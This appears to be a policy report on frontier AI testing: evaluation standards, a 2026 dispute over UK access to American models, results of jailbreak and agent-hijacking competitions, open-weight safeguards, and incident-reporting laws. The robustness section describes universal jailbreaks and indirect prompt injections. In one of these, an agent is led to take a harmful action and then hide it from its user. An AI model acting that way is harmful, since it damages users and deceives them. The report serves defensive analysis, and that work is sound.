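- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, but the members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how an ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test complete AI systems rather than models alone. They also had not decided how much to publish. This question matters most for relying on another country's results, because the details that let a foreign institute repeat a test of biological skills could also help someone misuse a model.

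Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That seems the right amount to tell the public, but other governments would need a private way to obtain the withheld material. Otherwise, they would have to take the most serious results on trust.

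### What must match before scores are comparable

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since wording that suits one model can hold another back. The guidance also recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on separate questions from those they use for the final score.

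A model's name is not enough to identify what an institute tested. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had quite different success rates. Companies that host the same open-weight model may also run it in compressed form or limit how much text it can handle. Under the guidance, evaluators should therefore record the version, the provider, the exact test code and all settings, including how much reasoning the model may do and whether its safeguards are on. For agents, they should also record the tools and the token limit.

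The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One institute could therefore accurately report 20% and another 89% for the same model. This problem is realistic, because Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks.

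The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out agent tests, attacks on safeguards and uplift studies, which provide much of the evidence on whether a frontier model is dangerous. The members plan to work on agents next.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

An institute with good methods still needs a model to test. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were a warning that institutes abroad could lose access. The controls applied to every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. They also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

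On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It said it was coordinating with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model to miss AISI's pre-release tests and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

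Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The dispute grew on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg called the request a change of policy in a report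 carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra does not show whether the policy changed, since American agencies may have tested that model first.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the British government avoided a public quarrel. It said the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was working closely with Washington and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, as did Anthropic to Politico.

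On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited talks with the US government and the developers, including talks at the UN and at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the talks were to "retain" access. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

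Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks when Narayan spoke, and he did not say whether AISI had access to it by then. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not part of the reported request.

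### Depending on another country's companies

Britain already had an agreement that should have helped. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and test them jointly, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements did not stop the White House from asking the companies to wait, and a company had good reason to agree if it had more to fear from the American government than from the British one.

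A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. The EU's powers likewise cover only models on the European market. If a law did cover the model, the developer might face contradictory demands from two governments.

The American argument for going first is reasonable if a model can find flaws in government systems. A short delay would do little harm if allies could still test the model before anyone else used it. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, which AISI had been unable to examine.

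Other countries are in an even less secure position. Burnham has offered them AISI's expertise, but any that rely on it also depend on Washington letting AISI see American models. AISI's 2026 agreements with Germany and Australia do not remove that dependence, because neither country has a developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that does not require early access, such as helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do. Narayan argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. These steps would make Britain a more useful partner, but they would not replace tests of unreleased American models in the next few years.

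### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to strengthen international cooperation when it leads the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four proposed safeguards: humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how companies manage the risks, and AI benefits the public.

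The third safeguard comes closest to addressing the problem, but it does not commit any government to share its test results or accept another's. To do that, the compact would need a common record of how each institute ran a test, including tests of agents. Institutes should also repeat some of each other's tests and publish the differences, so that governments have evidence of whose work they can trust. They would need a secure channel for details too dangerous to publish.

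The hardest part of the compact would be a rule on access. Governments could let the developer's home country test first for a fixed period, after which approved institutes abroad would receive the same version of the model before its release. The compact would not need to dictate how governments respond to the results, since two governments can accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable.

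Washington would have to accept a limit on its discretion, and there is little sign that it will. In September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The other G20 leaders could go ahead without him, as they did in 2025 with a declaration that covered AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. A compact without the United States could still standardise test records and let countries share work on released and open-weight models, but it could not guarantee early access to the American models that AISI most needs to test.

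## How is adversarial robustness tested, and how robust are the models?

Testers measure a model's robustness by attacking it and recording how often they succeed, how many attempts they need or how long the work takes. By these measures, the best-defended frontier models have become much harder to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the chance of hijacking an agent within 15 attempts at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But skilled attackers can still break even the best-defended models. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026.

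### What a success rate means

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents running on 22 frontier models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI, reports about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a rate of about 3.4%.

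That sounds low, but attackers can try again. The formula for at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies to attacks as well as to ordinary tasks. For 20 attempts at 3.4%, it gives

1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 0.50

An attacker with 20 attempts would therefore have an even chance of getting through. The table shows the same calculation for lower rates.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance within 20 attempts | Chance within 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
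|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 50% | 97% | About 20 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | About 140 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | About 690 |

If the success rate falls to a seventh, an attacker needs about seven times as many attempts. This could discourage someone typing by hand, but it may hardly slow an attacker who uses software.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse an attack once it works. The competition encouraged reuse by rewarding the number of successes. The AI Security Institute later described the 62,000 successes as "vulnerabilities", but many of them probably exploited the same weaknesses.

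Differences between targets can have the opposite effect. Suppose attacks succeed 6.8% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 3.4%, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds falls from 50% to 38%. The 50% figure shows how quickly small risks add up, but it is not a forecast for any particular model.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the model may still be vulnerable. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who records no successes in 300 attempts therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1% with the usual 95% confidence. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack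 that the tester tried.

### What expert hours measure

AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counts as successful when it reliably gets the model to give forbidden answers that are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Time is a sensible measure because once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can use it for many requests or share it with others.

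The result of a robustness test depends on who attacks and what help they have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful only" models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately. Outside attackers have none of these advantages, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But outsiders can pool their work and keep trying for months, while official testers have limited time before a release.

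Automation may make expert hours less useful as a measure of robustness. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, testers should also report how many queries it sent and how much the computing cost.

### Tests of the latest safeguards

The table lists the main results, starting with the most recent. The rows use different measures, so they do not form a ranking.

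| Models and date | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | Hijacking within 15 attempts | 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber jailbreaks | Refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.6, before its 2026 launch | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak | Found in every round, sometimes within hours |
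| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak | Found after six hours of work |
| 13 models, published March 2026 | Public competition | Hijacking, per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Two unnamed systems, published December 2025 | AISI | Universal biological jailbreak | 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other |
| 22 models, spring 2025 | Public competition | Attacks on agents, per attempt | 3.4% on average |

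The figure of 8.5% appears twice in the table, and Astra's 91.5% refusal rate means it also failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, but these figures cannot be compared. In Astra's hijacking test, the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, while the competition's figure is for a single attempt. If Astra were equally vulnerable in every scenario and attempts were independent, about 0.6% of attempts would succeed. But the same average could also mean that attackers nearly always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, which would be worse for anyone using an agent for those tasks.

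In an internal test, OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of hijacking attacks, up from 96.23%. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra to resist them. The result is good evidence that training works against familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it works against new ones.

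Gray Swan's test is more independent. It used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026, but their creators had developed them against earlier models. NIST concluded from the US centre's first hijacking experiments that evaluations need to adapt as systems become resistant to known attacks. A fixed set of attacks can show that a new model no longer has old weaknesses, but a determined attacker would look for new ones.

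The improvement in refusals, from 59% to 91.5%, comes from OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests. The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the separate filters in OpenAI's products, so the complete product should be harder to break than the model alone. OpenAI also tested the model against an automated attacker that could respond to its answers over several turns. The model passes only if it resists every attempt, which is a better standard than an average because an attacker may need only one success.

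Governments have published less evidence on Astra's safeguards. By late October, AISI had listed a study of the model's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks, but no separate test of its safeguards.

AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are known mainly through OpenAI. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing. These worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

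GPT-5.5's safeguards had failed in a similar way that spring. AISI's six-hour jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### How much safeguards improved by 2025

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives the clearest example of improvement. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert bypassed the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Bypassing the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

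The UK government's summary of the Trends Report makes too broad a claim when it says that the time had risen from minutes to hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The figure compares two systems in a single category, one of the most heavily defended. AISI did not name the systems, so readers cannot tell whether they came from the same developer. The increase in time also does not show that the risk fell 40-fold. AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is accurate or usable by a novice.

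However, the Trends Report also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) describes one model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have strong safeguards while leaving most subjects poorly defended.

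The uneven protection is partly deliberate. Developers add monitoring for the categories they consider most dangerous, and requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block. A filter for biological weapons inconveniences a few researchers, but an equally strict filter for hacking would hinder the security staff who defend networks.

More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Giving models more time to reason also brought little consistent benefit in the competition. Davies instead attributes the improvements to developers' effort and investment, which suggests that a company with weak safeguards could improve them without waiting for a better model.

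Government testing has contributed to some of these improvements. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards after AISI and CAISI tested several versions of them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### How easily attackers hijack agents

Agents that read outside material are exposed to more attackers than chatbots that only answer their users. In the 2025 competition, attacks through planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. These rates are higher than the 3.4% success rate per attempt because a session can contain many attempts.

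The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. Ordinary users would see failures less often, because the organisers had picked attacks that were known to work. The test shows what an attacker can achieve by reusing a collection of proven attacks.

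A follow-up competition tested whether attackers could also keep a hijacking hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios involving agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. For instance, an agent sorting email might mark an urgent contract deadline as read and then give its user a normal-looking summary of the inbox.

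The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and succeeded at these rates, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on the Claude model and eight on the Gemini model.

The ranking warrants caution because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. However, the models were not all tested under the same settings, as the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large gap between the best and worst models is probably real,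 but a difference of one percentage point may not be.

The competition also gave attackers more information than they would usually have. They could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound does not cover longer attacks, in which the attacker observes the agent's response and tries something else.

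Attackers succeeded at roughly the same rate throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of weaknesses to exploit. Some attacks worked on several developers' models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, noted that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a well-defended model and use it against organisations with weaker ones. If models from different developers share a weakness, buying from several developers protects a government less than it might expect.

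### Chinese models

CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to jailbreaks and hijacking than leading American ones. It more easily tricked DeepSeek agents into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over their users' login details. This matters to any business that lets an agent read its email, even one with no interest in geopolitics.

The result does not justify judging a model's security by its country of origin. In the 2026 competition, which included models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the attack success rate was highest against a Google model. The two exercises used different attacks and partly different sets of models, so their results do not contradict each other. Both are reasons for an organisation to test the particular model it plans to use.

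The comparison may also reflect how CAISI accesses the models. It usually tests American models through their developers' online services, which may add protections separate from the model itself. Customers would get the same protections, so the comparison is fair for a buyer, but it is less informative about how well each company trained its model.

Weaknesses can also lie in the software around a model. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. A test that sends questions to the model alone would probably have missed them.

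### Why open-weight models differ

A developer that runs its own model can block a new jailbreak, ban an abusive customer or add another filter, but it cannot do any of this for copies of an open-weight model that other people run. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones in AISI's tests.

Even that figure may overstate the protection, since someone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals with little effort and then needs no jailbreak. For open-weight models, a better measure of robustness against misuse would be how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards or to restore a dangerous ability that the developer tried to leave out.

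Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins. In October 2026 it reported that the filtering reduced the dangerous ability while largely preserving useful ones, but that the effect did not necessarily survive further training. The method could still be worthwhile if it forces an attacker to find scarce data and pay for the extra training.

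Open weights make deliberate misuse much harder to prevent, but a careful organisation can still defend an open-weight agent against hijacking by outsiders. It has no reason to remove the agent's safeguards, and it can add filters, restrict what the agent may do and require a person to approve payments.

Safeguards on closed models can still give defenders time, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer may be short because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cyber abilities.

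### What a policymaker can conclude

A single working universal jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but failing to find one does not prove that the safeguard is secure, because other testers or more time might uncover one. Ministers therefore have reason to be sceptical of any company that calls its model "jailbreak-proof".

Comparisons are reliable when testers use the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for each model. A government buying an agent can then reasonably prefer a model with an attack success rate of 0.5% to one with 8.5%. It should ask for results on tasks like its own, because a model with a good average can still be weak on the task the government needs. It should also ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks to the model.

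How often an agency suffers a successful attack depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Suppose an agent that reads public correspondence receives ten skilled hijacking attempts a month. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in a month and 45% in a year. At 8.5% per attempt, it is about 59% in a month. These rates come from a competition that favoured attackers, but an agency should still plan for some attacks to succeed even if it chooses the most robust model.

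The agency can limit the damage by giving the agent access only to the files it needs and requiring a person's approval before it sends sensitive data or spends money. These measures work however the attacker got in. They also make the agent slower and less useful, so it makes sense to apply them more strictly to an agent that handles tax records than to one that summarises public reports.

The EU requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but current measures of robustness give regulators no obvious pass mark. A maximum attack success rate would encourage companies to test with weak attacks, and a minimum number of expert hours would depend on who the experts were. A more workable rule would require companies to report the attack method, the number of attempts and the testers' access to the model with each result, and to let an outside team try new attacks. The regulator could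 then judge whether the safeguards are adequate for what the model can do.

### What became of the DARPA programme

Better measurement was one of the original aims of AI Forge, DARPA's research programme. DARPA's June 2026 report set five challenges on robustness:

- making models resilient to poisoned training data;
- defending systems against attackers who learn and adapt;
- protecting groups of agents when an attacker controls some of them;
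- securing systems that continue to learn from new data;
- creating benchmarks credible enough to support decisions on deployment.

The last of these addresses the problems with today's tests most directly. DARPA wanted common measures of performance under adaptive attack and a way to turn red-teaming findings into tests that others can repeat. These could let officials compare systems without relying on figures each company chose. The challenge on training data is also well founded. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, and AISI's 2025 research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning may be easier than previously believed.

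The programme has been slow to start. NSF expected a summer 2026 launch for the forum that brings together universities, companies and agencies. In August GovSignals still listed no active projects, and there is no public record of an award since then.

DARPA's priorities have also changed. The two robustness questions that GovSignals lists for the second cycle don't include credible benchmarking, though some of it may fit under the new heading of AI assurance.

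The rules do not ensure that anyone will work on it, because universities propose the subjects and the programme's council chooses among the teams. National laboratories cannot take part, even though several help the US centre test models for national-security risks. University teams will at least get cloud access to frontier models and computing power, which academic researchers often lack. Until they produce results, governments will have to rely mainly on competitions, AISI and CAISSI, and developers' own tests to judge how robust the models are.

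## Who must report an AI incident, and who responds?

Some attacks will get through even the best defences, so governments need to learn of AI incidents and have someone ready to deal with them. The EU and California require frontier developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York's rules start in January 2027. These laws cover reporting in far more detail than response.

The table compares them with the nearest equivalents in South Korea and China. A dash means that the position is unclear.

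| Rule and start date | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, serious cyber breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only as supporting data | Yes for models on the market; disputed before that |
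| EU AI Act, Article 73; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | The same harms, without the Code's addition | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by member states | No | Only systems on the EU market |
| California SB 53; January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Only some deception by a model | Yes, in separate risk summaries |
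| New York RAISE Act; January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | — | — |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; January 2026 | Operators of very large models, to the science ministry | No list of reportable incidents | None | 30 million won | No | — |
| China's cyber incident rules; November 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities or police | Cyber incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Under the Cybersecurity Law | No | Not separately |

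### The EU's graded deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It does not give a number of days. Those come from the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
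- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

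For example, a company might learn on 1 March that its agent had broken into a hospital's network. Its first report would be due by 6 March. If it filed on that day, its first update would be due by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, it would have until 30 June to explain the cause in full. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a difficult case could stay open for much longer.

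The five-day deadline goes further than the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines "serious incident" by the harms in the other three deadlines, without mentioning cyber breaches. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it need not report stolen weights until someone causes harm with them. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible, so a power cut that engineers fix by the evening might not qualify.

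The European Commission defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must include near-miss data only when it seems connected to an incident they are already reporting. If a company stops an agent moments before it shuts down a power station, the company does not have to report it under the Code's deadlines. This is a weakness, since near misses could warn other developers before anyone gets hurt.

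The Code's definition of "use" includes a developer's own use of its model, so a developer may have to report an incident that happens inside the company. It is unsettled whether the Act's exemption for research and testing removes this duty for models that are not yet on the market.

The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal, a group of law firms, would have expected the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official reading several reports on one incident needs to know which facts are provisional.

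### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect people's safety or access to important services. Providers of these systems report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the law, that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. Article 55 sets no such deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a frontier model.

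The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. The Act also required official guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission then planned to develop the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

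Lawmakers tried to limit duplicate reports. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, or its AI is part of a medical device, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A California State Assembly analysis instead describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself, a difference that matters for a theft, which a company may not discover for months.

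The range of reportable incidents is narrow. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and misuse generally counts only if it leads to a catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Most harmful incidents would fall well below that threshold.

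If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet harmed anyone, a company that had signed the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office. California would not require the company to report it.

California requires large developers to send the OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before a model is released, which an incident report cannot do. But a summary of a company's own risk assessment is weaker evidence than a report of something that happened.

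The public cannot get incident reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the versions that go to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The California Legislature also allowed the OES and the attorney general to pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies once they have weighed the risks to trade secrets and security. The OES must publish an anonymised summary each year, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

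LawAI considers it unclear what consequences the reports will have. Under the law, the OES receives reports and the attorney general can seek penalties, but neither has a duty to contain an incident.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a fifth of California's usual deadline. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. A company with models in both states will probably have to write its first report to meet New York's deadline and then send something similar to California.

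### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of their safety work. It doesn't require them to report each incident by a deadline, so the ministry may know a company's response plan but learn of an actual incident from the news. The government promised at least a year without fines after the law took effect.

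China has the shortest deadlines, but it wrote them for cybersecurity in general. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a sufficiently serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have had four. These rules would cover a damaging attack on an AI company's servers but are poorly suited to AI malfunctions. Separate rules for generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, but don't set a deadline in hours. A chatbot that gives dangerous but legal medical advice could fall outside both sets of rules.

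### Voluntary systems

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025 so that governments can compare reports from different countries. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. The framework creates no duty to report, but it may influence the laws that do. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the EU would seek to align its monitoring with the framework "wherever possible". The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news, so it cannot find those that companies have kept quiet.

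The most established voluntary system in the United States is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between companies and government agencies run by CISA. CISA released the playbook in January 2025. It explains how partners can share information about AI vulnerabilities and cyber incidents, how the law protects what they share, and what CISA will do with it. It was not written for malfunctions. Raunak and Cihon took NIST's working definition of an attack on AI from this playbook.

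The planned AI information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, has made less progress. It would be the first such centre to cover a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 3 February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that officials had a draft memo on how to set it up and were considering several options. He wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel it needed to build a parallel group.

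On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, utilities and banks will use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice, and that engineers from industry and government will decide which flaws to fix first. The White House did not name the companies, but Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that developers of open-source AI models would take part.

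Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI tools find, before anyone exploits them. It checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Reusing this platform probably helped it start quickly. But Gold Eagle does not fill the gap left by the AI-ISAC, because a company whose own agent has gone wrong has no software flaw to submit.

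CISA helps manage Gold Eagle, wrote the JCDC playbook and is involved in planning the AI-ISAC, but it is not part of the AI task force. Experts told Geller that its absence could cause problems when the task force works with critical infrastructure operators.

The national AI incident database that India proposed in its November 2025 governance guidelines is still only a plan. India's cybersecurity rules already require organisations to report certain attacks, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. As in the United States, the established route for reporting to the authorities covers attacks but not malfunctions.

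### Response to an attack and to a malfunction

The developer can respond to an incident by closing accounts or withdrawing a model, and the organisation using the AI can disconnect it. The authority that receives the report usually cannot stop the incident directly.

NIST's guide for cyber incidents, SP 800-61, divides incident handling into preparation, detection, response and recovery. Lessons from each incident are used to improve preparation. At the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon presented this lifecycle and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from cyber incidents.

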